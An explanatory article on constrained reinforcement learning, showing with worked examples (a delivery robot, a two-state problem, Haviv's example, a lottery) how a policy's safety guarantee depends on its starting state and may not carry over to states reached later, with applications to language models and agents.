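# How safety guarantees for constrained AI policies depend on the starting state

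## What does it mean for a policy to meet a safety limit from a starting state?

A constrained policy is a decision rule that performs a task as well as possible while keeping some measure of harm below a fixed limit. Engineers build such policies for robots and vehicles, and since about 2023 researchers have trained language models in the same way. Whether a policy stays within its limit depends on its starting state, the situation in which it begins. Developers usually check the limit from one starting state, or on average over a mixture of them, and a policy that passes the check can still exceed the limit from another.

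The theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving numerical feedback. The field's standard model of safety is the constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) credits this model to Eitan Altman's 1999 work.

### States, actions and costs

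The model divides an activity into steps. At each step the system is in some state, a full description of its situation, and takes an action. The current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, regardless of how the system reached the current state (the Markov property). A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A run is a sequence of states and actions from a starting state to the end. The starting distribution β gives the probability β(s) that a run begins in state s.

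Each step earns a reward, which measures progress on the task, and may incur a safety cost, a number assigned to a harmful or risky step such as a collision or a toxic sentence. An engineer could combine the two by multiplying the cost by a weight and subtracting it from the reward, but would then have to decide how many deliveries are worth one collision. A separate limit lets the engineer state the tolerable amount of harm directly. Many algorithms then search for the weight themselves. As Kushwaha and colleagues describe it, they raise the weight when the policy exceeds its limit and lower it when the policy is below the limit. The right weight can depend on where runs begin, so the best policy can too, unlike in a problem without a limit.

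Adding up costs needs some care when runs are long or endless. The usual device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, an accident a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. The expected cost from a state s is then

V(s) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … | the run starts in s ],

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps and E is the average over all the runs that the policy could produce from s, each weighted by its probability. If every run ends, γ can be 1, and V(s) is simply the average total cost. A low γ makes a policy whose harms come late look safer than it is, so anyone reading a safety claim should ask which γ lies behind it.

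The meaning of V(s) also depends on how the designer defines the cost. If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 everywhere else, V(s) is essentially the probability of failure (discounted, if γ is below 1), and a limit of 0.01 allows failure in about one run in a hundred.

The cost limit is a number d. For a given starting distribution the average cost is

J(β) = Σ β(s) V(s),

with the sum running over all states s. The constrained Markov decision process is the problem of finding, among the policies with J(β) ≤ d, the one with the highest expected reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count this one among the most popular, partly because the cost then has the same mathematical form as the reward and the same methods work on both.

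Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that J(β) is linear in β. Once the policy is fixed, so is every V(s), and the starting distribution only supplies the weights. Changing where runs begin can therefore change the average even if the policy stays the same.

### A robot with a braking limit

Suppose a delivery robot makes trips around a site, and every trip ends. It incurs a safety cost of 1 each time it brakes hard, and γ is 1, so V(s) is the expected number of hard-braking events on a trip that begins in state s. The limit is 1 per trip.

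Hard braking is a reasonable thing to count. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) describes a Google study that defined it, for cars, as a deceleration of more than 3 metres per second squared. In data from California and Virginia, road segments with more hard braking had higher crash rates after the researchers adjusted for traffic volume, road type and slope. Segments with a ramp also had a higher crash risk in both states. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many segments as reported crashes did, so it can be measured much more quickly. The study concerns stretches of road, and the researchers draw no conclusion about how safely a driver behaves regardless of place. For a robot, then, a low count is evidence of safety but not proof of it.

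The robot normally leaves from the Dock. From there it enters the Corridor with probability 0.9 and the Ramp with probability 0.1, and it never brakes hard on the way to either. It never enters the Yard on a trip from the Dock.

| State | Probability that a trip from the Dock enters it | Expected hard-braking events from there, V | Within the limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 1 (the start) | 0.5 | Yes |
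| Corridor | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
| Ramp | 0.1 | 5 | No |
| Yard | 0 | 8 | No |

The value for the Dock follows from the two states after it: V(Dock) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. An engineer who tests the robot from the Dock will see an average of one hard-braking event every two trips and will correctly report that the policy meets the limit. Colleagues who test the same robot will see an average of five events per trip if they start it on the Ramp and eight if they start it in the Yard. All three results are correct because each number describes the policy and a starting state together. A different policy, such as one that takes the Ramp at walking pace, would have different numbers.

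### Safe from one start, on average, or from every start

People use "the policy is safe" to mean three different things. The narrowest is that the policy is safe from one starting state s, such as the robot's Dock, so V(s) ≤ d. Another is that the policy is safe on average over a stated starting distribution β, so J(β) ≤ d, which is called an average constraint. The most demanding is that the policy is safe from every starting state in a set, so V(s) ≤ d for each state s in the set, which is called a state-wise constraint.

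A policy that is safe on average may not be safe from every start. Suppose the robot's owner starts 95% of trips at the Dock, where the expected cost is 0.5, and 5% in the Yard, where it is 8. The average cost is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.875, which is within the limit of 1, even though the expected cost of every trip from the Yard is eight times the limit. The average stays within the limit as long as no more than one trip in fifteen starts in the Yard. If the owner later starts 10% of trips there, the average rises to 1.25 and the policy exceeds the limit, although the robot hasn't changed.

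A policy that meets the limit d from every starting state also meets it on average, because an average of numbers that are all at most d is itself at most d. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for constrained reinforcement learning. It uses the result to argue against limits on averages, on the grounds that they allow any particular state to be unsafe and give no way of finding out which states are.

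If costs are never negative, a limit on the average also limits the expected cost from each start. No single term can exceed the sum, so β(s)V(s) ≤ d, and V(s) is at most d/β(s). For the Yard, with its 5% of trips, that caps the expected cost at 20 hard-braking events when the limit is 1. The cap is loosest for the rarest starts. If d is 0, every start with a positive probability must have an expected cost of 0, so the average constraint is equivalent to the state-wise constraint on those starts. The two constraints therefore differ only when a designer tolerates some harm, as in most applications of the model. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast the standard model's single condition on the average with a condition that must hold at every state to which the starting distribution gives positive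 probability.

A state-wise constraint still involves averaging, because V(s) is an average over runs. A value of 1 could mean one hard-braking event on every trip or ten on every tenth trip. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with hard safety constraints, points out that the standard formulation averages over both starting states and runs, so a policy can satisfy it while individual runs violate the safety condition. Some formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues remove the averaging over runs by requiring the total cost of a run to stay within the limit with probability 1. The choice between averaging over runs and limiting every run is separate from the choice of starting states, so a policy can keep every run from the Dock within some limit and still do badly in the Yard.

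From some starting states, no policy can meet the limit. Ma and colleagues give the example of a car that must brake for an obstacle and can slow by at most 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop, so if a run begins at that speed 30 metres from the obstacle, no policy can prevent the collision. They call a state feasible if at least one policy meets the limit from it, and they impose their state-wise constraint only on feasible starting states. When V(s) is above d, the cause may be the policy or the starting state, and one cannot tell which from V(s) alone. A better policy would fix the first problem, but the second requires some way of keeping runs from beginning in that state.

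### Starts the policy could have reached, and starts it never visits

The Ramp and the Yard are both unsafe starts for a policy that is safe from the Dock, but they relate to the Dock differently. The robot enters the Ramp on one trip in ten from the Dock, so the Ramp is a reachable state, meaning one that the policy enters with positive probability from the given start. V(Dock) already includes the Ramp's cost with a weight of 0.1. A long enough test from the Dock will include trips over the Ramp.

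Such starts come up whenever someone asks about a run already under way. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) describes a robot that arrives in a crowded area or a narrow passage near people. The standard limit applies only from the initial state, so the policy may meet it because uneventful runs offset dangerous ones, or because low costs early in a run offset high costs later. The people nearby care about the risk from the moment the robot arrives. Whether a guarantee passes to the states a policy reaches later is a separate mathematical question. In the robot's case, it does not pass to the Ramp.

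V(Dock) does not depend on V(Yard), and would be 0.5 whether V(Yard) were 0 or 800. The standard method of solving a small constrained problem is a linear programme, which computes how often the best policy should visit each state and take each action there. The probability of an action in a state is then its share of the visits to that state. For a state with no visits, that share is zero divided by zero. Tercan and Ozay note that the policy there can be arbitrary, because runs from the given starting distribution never reach it. A solver could therefore choose the most dangerous action available in the Yard and still return a policy that is optimal and within its limit from the Dock.

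Modern policies are usually neural networks, which output an action for any state. A network trained only on trips from the Dock will still act in the Yard, based on what it learned in the states it saw. This may turn out well, but training did not apply the cost limit to trips that start in the Yard.

### Language models as policies

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes how this fits the constrained model. The state is the sequence of tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old sequence with the new token added. The language model is the policy, since it gives a probability for each possible next token after any sequence. A special end token finishes the run.

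In their version, every run begins from the same start-of-text marker. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the prompt as the starting state. This suits safety questions better because developers and users write the prompt and the model has no control over it. A starting state then contains the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user's prompt. The starting distribution is the mixture of prompts the model receives.

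Researchers also work with larger steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training on human preferences as using runs that consist of one prompt and one whole response. An agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its runs have many steps, and its actions include tool calls as well as text. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) models language agents with an explicit starting distribution, states that include web pages and tool outputs, and actions such as clicking on an element or calling a tool.

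*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, treats an agent's state as its context, the text the model receives at each request. After each action, the surrounding software appends the model's output and the tool's reply to the context, and may shorten or summarise the result before the next request. But the context leaves out much of the world, and Zhang and colleagues treat the full state of the world as something the agent only partly observes. An agent can therefore receive identical prompts in two different starting states. If its tools can reach a test folder in one and a company's live customer records in the other, a careless deletion carries a different risk in each. For an agent, the starting state has to include the condition of its tools and files along with the prompts.

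When the starting state is a prompt, a model can likewise be safe on one prompt, safe on average over a collection of prompts, or safe on every prompt in the collection. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought constrained reinforcement learning into the training of language models on human feedback. They first wrote their limit for every prompt and every response, then replaced it with a limit on the average, on the grounds that reinforcement learning does not easily enforce the stricter one.

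The safety cost comes from a second model, trained on human judgements, which scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. Negative costs make a limit on the average an even weaker guarantee. Peng and colleagues give an example of two prompts whose responses score −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is harmful. The cap of d/β(s) on the cost from each start also no longer applies, because a sufficiently harmless response to one prompt can offset any amount of harm on another.

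Reachability works differently for a language model than for a robot on a small site. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) models an agent's state as its whole history, which grows only by adding to the end. Under that assumption, a run that begins with one system prompt can never reach a context that begins with another. A new system prompt is therefore like the Yard, and a later point in the same conversation or task is like the Ramp. Software that rewrites the context weakens this separation somewhat, but it would have to replace the system prompt to remove it. In practice, a model trained on many prompts behaves similarly on similar ones, and developers rely on this. They have to measure how well the model generalises, because meeting a limit on the prompts used in training or testing does not guarantee similar behaviour on new ones.

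## Why does the best policy under a safety limit change with the starting state?

In a decision problem with no safety limit, one policy earns the highest expected reward from every starting state, so it is also the best policy for every starting distribution. With an average constraint, the best policy for one starting distribution is generally not the best for another, and it may break the limit there.

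### One best policy when there is no limit

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls a policy uniformly optimal if it is optimal for all starting distributions at the same time, and proves that such a policy exists whenever the states and actions are finite in number and the discount factor is below 1. The proof rests on the Bellman equation. Let W(s) be the highest expected total reward that any policy can earn from state s. Then

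W(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the expected reward of the step, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. The starting distribution doesn't appear in the equation. Exactly one set of values W solves it, and a policy that picks a maximising action in each state earns W(s) from every s. If the delivery robot's only aim were to finish trips quickly, its fastest way off the Ramp would be the same however it came to be there.

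A safety limit applies to a total over whole runs, averaged over all the starting states. How much of the limit a policy can use in one state therefore depends on how much it uses in the others and how often runs visit them, so an engineer cannot choose the action for each state separately. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) gives this reason for an example in which an agent has limited resources. Each of the example's two policies is the only optimal one for its own starting state and is suboptimal from others.

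### Left and Right

A problem with two states is enough to show the effect. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) describes such a problem using a safety score instead of a safety cost. The score is the cost with its sign reversed, so higher is safer, and the limit requires the expected total score to be at least 0.

| State | Action | Reward | Safety score | Next state |
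|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Stay | 0 | 0 | Left |
| Left | Go right | 1 | −1 | Right |
| Right | Stay (the only action) | 1 | 1 | Right |

The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. Let β be the probability that a run starts in Left, and let p be the probability that the policy stays when it is in Left. Since Right offers no choice, p describes the whole policy. From Left, the expected reward is 1 − p and the expected score is −(1 − p). From Right, both are 1. Averaging over the two starts gives

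average reward = β(1 − p) + (1 − β) = 1 − βp,

average score = −β(1 − p) + (1 − β) = 1 − 2β + βp.

The limit requires 1 − 2β + βp ≥ 0, which means p ≥ (2β − 1)/β. The reward falls as p rises, so the best policy takes the smallest p that the limit allows. If β is at most 0.5, that is p = 0, and the policy always goes right. If β is above 0.5, it is

p* = (2β − 1)/β.

The best policy therefore depends on β. At β = 0.6, p* is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, and the average score is 1 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 0, exactly at the limit. The same policy scores −2/3 on runs that start in Left, so its average score falls to −1/3 if the share of those runs rises to 0.8. The policy is then unsafe and no longer the best. The following table gives the same calculation for four policies, each the best for a different β.

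| Policy is best for | p* | Average reward there | Score at β = 0.6 | Score at β = 0.8 | Score from Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1 |
| β = 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0 | −1/3 | −2/3 |
| β = 0.8 | 3/4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | −1/4 |
| β = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

A policy that is best for a share β₀ of at least 0.5 has an average score of 1 − β/β₀ when the true share is β. If the share rises above β₀, the policy exceeds the limit, because the optimisation left no margin. If the share falls below β₀, the policy stays safe but earns less than it could. For example, the policy tuned for β = 0.8 earns 0.55 at β = 0.6, where the best policy earns 0.8.

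### How safe starts offset unsafe ones

At β = 0.6, the 40% of runs that start in Right each score 1, adding 0.4 to the average. The limit lets the policy use up that surplus on the other 60% of runs, at 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 of a point each, so it goes right from Left two times in three. At β = 0.8, the surplus is 0.2 over 80% of the runs, or a quarter of a point each. The safe runs that start in Right don't benefit the people affected by a run from Left.

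The example does not need negative costs. Adding 1 to every cost and to the limit gives an equivalent problem in which staying in Left costs 1, going right costs 2, Right costs nothing, and the limit d is 1. The expected cost from Left under the best policy is then 2 − p* = 1/β, which equals the cap of d/β(s) on the cost from a single start.

The best policy can also depend on the starting state when the discount factor is above 0. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study the same problem with a discount factor of 1/4 and find that if 7/9 of runs start in Left, the only optimal policy stays half the time. Their formulas also imply that the conflict disappears at a discount factor of 1/2 or more. The later points for being in Right then make up for the point lost getting there, so the policy can always go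 right.

At β = 0.6, the best policy has to randomise. Always staying is safe and earns 0.4. Always going right earns 1 but is unsafe, with an average score of −0.2. The best policy earns 0.8, twice as much as the safe policy that never randomises. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that, with n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states.

Randomisation also means that an engineer cannot find the best policy by finding the right weight on safety, λ, and then solving an ordinary problem without a limit. Going right from Left is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. For every β strictly between 0.5 and 1, the right weight is λ = 1, at which the two actions tie. Every value of p is then equally good in the weighted problem, although only one is best in the constrained problem. The best policy changes with β across this range while the weight stays the same, so the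 engineer cannot work out the policy from the weight. Szepesvári calls this shortcut the scalarization fallacy.

### The best action can differ between single starts

Szepesvári's notes distinguish uniform optimality over single starting states from uniform optimality over starting distributions. Left and Right have the first but not the second. Always staying is the best policy from Left alone, because no other policy meets the limit, and it is as good as any other from Right alone. It falls short only when the starting distribution mixes the two states. At β = 0.6, it earns half of what the best policy does.

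In other problems the best policy differs even between single starting states. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse an example that Moshe Haviv published in 1996. The long-run share of time spent in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. From state x, the run moves with probability 1/2 to a region that pays nothing and where it is in a bad state 20% of the time. Otherwise it moves to state y, the only place with a decision. Action a leads to a region that pays $10 a step, and action b leads to one that pays $20 a step and where the run is in a bad state 10% of the time.

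If a run starts at y, the best action is b, since 10% is within the limit. If it starts at x, choosing b at y gives an expected share of ½ × 20% + ½ × 10% = 15%, which is over the limit, so only a is safe. Choosing a is also safe when the run starts at y, but it earns half as much as b. No fixed choice at y is therefore best for both starts, though a policy that depended on where the run began could choose correctly each time.

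For this reason the standard theory treats the starting distribution as part of the problem. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, list it among the objects that define a constrained process, alongside the rewards and the discount factor. They prove that, under technical conditions and for a given starting distribution, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, even when there are infinitely many states. According to *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023), most of the literature fixes a starting state or distribution because a policy's feasibility and optimality may both depend on it.

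### Occupancy measures and the states that no run visits

Since the Bellman equation alone no longer finds the best policy, the standard exact method is the linear programme over visits. Its unknowns are the occupancy measure μ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that a run is in state s and takes action a there:

μ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in s and taking a at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

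The expected total reward of a policy is Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) and its expected total cost is Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a), where c(s, a) is the cost of the step. Both are linear in μ. The programme chooses non-negative numbers μ(s, a) that maximise the first sum and keep the second at or below d. The numbers must also describe visits that some policy could produce, which requires, for every state s′,

Σ μ(s′, a) over actions a = β(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a) over all s and a.

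The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side counts the runs that start there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The starting distribution appears in this equation, so changing that distribution changes which occupancy measures are feasible. Grand-Clément observes that this makes uniform optimality harder to prove from occupancy measures than from the values W, which do not involve the starting distribution.

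In the Left and Right problem with a discount factor of 0, the visits to Left add up to β and the visits to Right to 1 − β. Under the limit, the visits on which the policy goes right from Left can add up to at most 1 − β. Dividing by all the visits to Left, the policy can go right with probability at most (1 − β)/β. At β = 0.6 this is 2/3, which agrees with p* = 1/3.

If β is 0, Left is never visited, so the programme leaves the policy there undetermined, as it does in the robot's Yard. Grand-Clément gives every action equal probability in such states, while Szepesvári allows any probabilities.

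Grand-Clément gives an example, without constraints, of the harm such gaps can do. From the start, a policy can go to either of two middle states, and in each, one action leads to a good end and the other to a bad one. One policy goes to the first middle state and acts correctly there, but would act wrongly in the second. Another policy does the reverse. Both are optimal because neither visits the state where it would act wrongly. A policy that averages their action probabilities in every state reaches the bad end half the time.

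Without a safety limit, an engineer can solve the problem as if every state had some chance of being the start, obtain a uniformly optimal policy, and use it from the real start at no loss. With a limit, adding starts changes the problem, because they count toward the average. Including a state in training also doesn't ensure that the policy stays within the limit when it starts there. Suppose every run really begins in Right, and the engineer sets β to 0.5 so that training includes Left. The solution in Left is no longer arbitrary, but it is p = 0, the least safe choice there.

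### Coverage assumptions in convergence proofs

When an algorithm searches for the weight on safety during training, its policies often swing back and forth. The classic guarantees apply to a policy drawn at random from all those produced during training, and any one of these may badly violate the safety limit. Recent theory therefore seeks guarantees for the final policy, known as last-iterate guarantees. Ding and colleagues explain that they could not use existing proofs for two-player games because those proofs rely on policies that are optimal in all states at once.

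Most last-iterate proofs assume coverage, meaning that the starting distribution gives every state a positive probability. For one of their results, Ding and colleagues use this assumption to turn a small error in the occupancy measure into a small error in the policy. The proof divides by the visits to each state, so the bound contains 1 divided by the smallest starting probability, which is a factor of 1,000 if that probability is one in a thousand. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, rely on a one-to-one match between policies and occupancy measures. That match fails if some states are never visited, because policies that differ only in those states have the same occupancy measure.

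Coverage is a strong requirement. For a language model whose state is the text so far, it would mean starting runs from every possible partial text. In Chen, As and Krause's formulation, every run starts from the same marker, so only that state is covered.

Later that year, the same group removed the coverage assumption in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares nine earlier last-iterate results for problems with finite tables of states and actions. Seven assume coverage, one gives no speed of convergence, and one applies only to runs of fixed length. The new method adds a small bonus for randomness to the reward, so that each weight on safety has exactly one best policy and a small change in the weight changes that policy only a little. To come within ε of both the best reward and the safety limit, it needs on the order of 1/ε^3.5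 policy updates when it makes one update per change of weight. The group's earlier method assumed coverage and needed on the order of 1/ε^6. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is about 3,000 updates instead of a million.

The new guarantee still concerns the average over the training distribution. In the Left and Right problem with β = 0.6, a method that converges perfectly reaches p = 1/3, which scores −2/3 from Left. If every run starts in Right, the limit does not bind and the correct weight on safety is 0. The linear programme leaves the policy's behaviour in Left open, so the bonus for randomness determines it. That bonus does not take safety into account, and the policy goes right almost every time.

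## Does a safety guarantee carry over to states the policy reaches later?

A guarantee from one starting state carries over to later states only in a weakened form. The original limit restricts the policy less in states that runs reach less often or later. In rare or distant states, the limit that carries over can be so loose that no behaviour would break it. A limit of zero is the exception, since it applies unchanged in every reachable state.

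### The inherited limit

Take a policy that chooses its action from the current state alone, and suppose that costs are never negative. Let x be the starting state, y a state that runs may enter, and τ the step of the first visit to y. Split the cost of each run at that step. The part before it is at least 0. From step τ on, the run behaves like one that began in y, except that its costs carry an extra factor of γ^τ because they come τ steps later. Runs that never enter y also cost at least 0, and γ^τ counts as 0 for them. Averaging over all runs gives

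V(x) ≥ E[γ^τ] V(y), and therefore V(y) ≤ V(x) / E[γ^τ].

De Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout (2025) use the same split in *Controlling the low-temperature Ising model using spatiotemporal Markov decision theory* to write a policy's total reward in terms of first-visit times.

In the robot example γ is 1, so E[γ^τ] for the Ramp is the probability that a trip from the Dock enters it, which is 0.1. The limit of 1 at the Dock therefore guarantees only that V(Ramp) is at most 10. The actual values, 0.5 at the Dock and 5 on the Ramp, make the two sides of the inequality equal because all the hard braking on these trips happens after the robot enters the Ramp. Similar examples exist for any V(x) and E[γ^τ] if individual costs can be large enough, so those two numbers alone give no tighter bound.

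The argument also works for a group of states. Let τ be the first visit to any state whose expected cost is at least K. The same steps give E[γ^τ] ≤ V(x)/K. With γ = 1 and a limit of 1, at most one trip in eight from the Dock can enter a state at least as dangerous as the Yard, where V is 8. A limit on expected cost at the start therefore caps how often runs reach dangerous states, but a state that runs rarely reach can still be very dangerous.

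Discounting weakens the bound further. Suppose that γ is 0.99, the limit at x is 1, no step costs more than 1, and 1% of runs enter y, always at step 100. Then E[γ^τ] is 0.01 × 0.99^100, or about 0.00366, and the bound on V(y) is about 273. This rules out nothing, because the discounted total of costs of at most 1 per step can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Even a policy that incurred the maximum cost at every step from y onward would add only 0.37 to V(x), well within the limit. If runs enter y at step 100, the bound rules out some values of V(y) only when more than about 2.7% of runs do so. If they enter after step 458, it rules out none, even if every run enters y.

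If costs can be negative, the derivation fails, because harmless stretches of a run can offset harmful ones. Wachi and colleagues assume costs between 0 and 1 and note that their theoretical results require nonnegative costs. A language model's learned safety scores can be negative, so if a developer adds them up over a run, a limit at the prompt implies nothing about any particular later point.

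### A limit of zero

If V(x) is 0 and costs are never negative, the bound gives V(y) ≤ 0 for every reachable state y. Every run from x also has zero total cost, except for a set of runs with probability zero, because non-negative costs can't average to zero otherwise. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) calls this the flawless setting, in which the probability of ever encountering damage is zero. Its algorithm learns a barrier function, which encodes whether choices satisfy the constraint, separately from the reward.

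Few applications can meet a limit of zero. A robot working among people nearly always has some chance of a collision. A language model typically gives every token a probability above zero, so some harmful text is possible from any prompt unless other software blocks it.

### Haviv's example and the residual limit

With a limit above zero, a policy that is optimal from its starting state can be a poor choice from the states it reaches later. In Haviv's example, the best policy from x chooses a at y because half the runs from x go to the first region instead, where they spend 20% of their time in bad states. But a run that reaches y has the same possible futures as one that starts there, and for a run that starts at y, b is safe and gives a higher reward.

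This conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that an optimal policy is also optimal from every state it reaches. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) concludes that a limit on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates the principle.

Chong and colleagues replied that the policy is still optimal at y, but for a different limit. The runs that go to the first region use up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the allowed 0.125. The remaining 0.025 has to cover the half of the runs that reach y, so those runs may spend at most 0.025/0.5 = 5% of their time in bad states. This is the residual limit, and b, at 10%, exceeds it. In general, if runs are in y at a given time with probability p, and the other runs have an average bad share of w, a limit of d at the start becomes

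d + (d − w)(1 − p)/p

at y. If the other runs incur no cost at all, w is 0 and the formula reduces to d/p, which is the inherited limit with γ = 1. The proof assumes that one weight on safety makes the policy's action the best choice in every state it reaches. That weight stays the same along the run, and only the limit changes.

### The lottery

The residual limit is stricter than the original in Haviv's example, but looser in one constructed by Chong and colleagues. In their example, a person wins a lottery with a small probability ε and then either squanders the money or saves it. A person who loses chooses whether to buy a yacht. The limit allows an expected 30% of time spent broke. Losers who buy the yacht are broke 40% of the time, so the plan is not to buy it, which leaves them broke 20% of the time.

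The losers' unused 10 percentage points then pass to the winners. Chong and colleagues calculate that the limit after a win tightens by 0.1(1 − 1/ε). This is negative, so the limit actually loosens, to 0.2 + 0.1/ε, which is 120% for ε = 0.1 and 1,020% for ε = 0.01. Nobody can be broke more than 100% of the time, so once ε is below one in eight, winning is rare enough that the limit no longer restricts winners at all, and they can squander everything. Chong and colleagues give the more cautious threshold of one in eleven.

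*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives a version in which each outcome has a level of satisfaction and a probability of bankruptcy. The chance of winning is 0.1, and the probability of bankruptcy may not exceed 0.3.

| Outcome | Choice | Satisfaction | Probability of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win | Save | 30 | 0.05 |
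| Lose | Squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose | Save | 10 | 0.2 |

Always saving gives an average satisfaction of 12 and a bankruptcy risk of 0.185. Squandering only after a win gives 14 and a risk of 0.28, which is within the limit of 0.3. Squandering after every loss gives a risk of at least 0.365, which exceeds the limit. The best plan without randomisation is therefore to squander only after a win, even though bankruptcy is then certain. If the winner solved the problem again at that point with the same limit, they would choose to save.

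If the planner may randomise, it uses the remaining risk allowance after losses, because squandering then adds more satisfaction per unit of risk. Squandering after a win adds 20 units of satisfaction for 0.95 of extra risk, or about 21 per unit of risk. After a loss it adds 10 for 0.2, or 50 per unit. The best randomised plan saves after every win and squanders after about 64% of losses. It earns 17.75, but the risk after a loss rises to about 0.33, which is over the limit. No single weight on safety makes it optimal to squander only after a win, since the weight would have to be below about 21 to justify squandering after a win and above 50 to justify saving after a loss. The residual-limit theorem therefore does not strictly cover that plan. An expected limit can permit extreme behaviour in a rare state, but the best policy takes the extra risk wherever it earns the most reward per unit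 of risk.

### Time consistency

Both examples lack time consistency. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) defines a plan as time consistent if, at every later time, the rest of the plan is still optimal whatever the situation by then. Chong and colleagues cite a related definition by Alexander Shapiro, under which the best decision in a state should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. In Haviv's example, a run at y can no longer enter the first region, but the 20% of bad time there still rules out b.

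A limit on the variance of the total cost can cause stranger behaviour, as an example from Chow and Pavone shows. The first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. One policy incurs a cost of 10 in the second stage in both cases, so its total is 10 or 20. Another incurs 20 after the lucky start and 10 after the unlucky one, so its total is always 20. If the limit is below 25, only the second policy meets it, so a decision maker who has just been lucky deliberately incurs a loss.

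One way to restore time consistency is to include more in the state. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) uses the entire probability distribution of the ordinary state. Carpentier and his co-authors note that this usually makes the computation intractable, and that the strategies still depend on the original limit. They instead add the current limit to the state. After each random event, the limit moves up or down by amounts that average to zero, and the final cost must be at or below the limit's last value with probability 1. In the lottery, the limit could move from 0.3 to 1.2 after a win and to 0.2 after a loss. Some training methods track the remaining budget in a similar way.

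A time-consistent plan may still be reckless. Chow and Pavone also carry a running limit, and they report that the resulting plan saves after both a win and a loss, for a satisfaction of 12. They overlook the plan that squanders after a win, which meets the same limit and gives a satisfaction of 14. They prove that the problem with a running limit has the same optimal value as the original, so their method cannot rule out that plan. It makes the plan consistent by setting a limit after a win that allows squandering.

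Haviv blamed the form of the constraint. Chong and colleagues answered that Bellman's principle does not require optimality for the same problem at every state, and that a run may reasonably use up part of a limit on the way. They conceded that this would probably not satisfy Haviv, because a limit arguably should not depend on what happened in the past. Which side is right depends on what the limit is for. If it caps the total harm of an operation, such as a fleet's expected accidents over a year, harm in one place leaves less allowance for harm elsewhere, and a is the right choice at y. If it is the most risk that anyone should face in a given situation, harm in a region that the run has already avoided is irrelevant, and the limit should apply at y directly. For the people near the robot's Ramp, the second reading is the natural one.

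### Limits on every run

Haviv proposed replacing the limit on the average with a sample-path constraint, which every run must satisfy with probability 1. Chong and colleagues note that a policy satisfies such a constraint from a state x if and only if it satisfies it from every state reachable from x. In the lottery, this rules out squandering after a win. In a variant where a winner can afford a yacht without exceeding the limit, the constraint allows buying one after a win but not after a loss.

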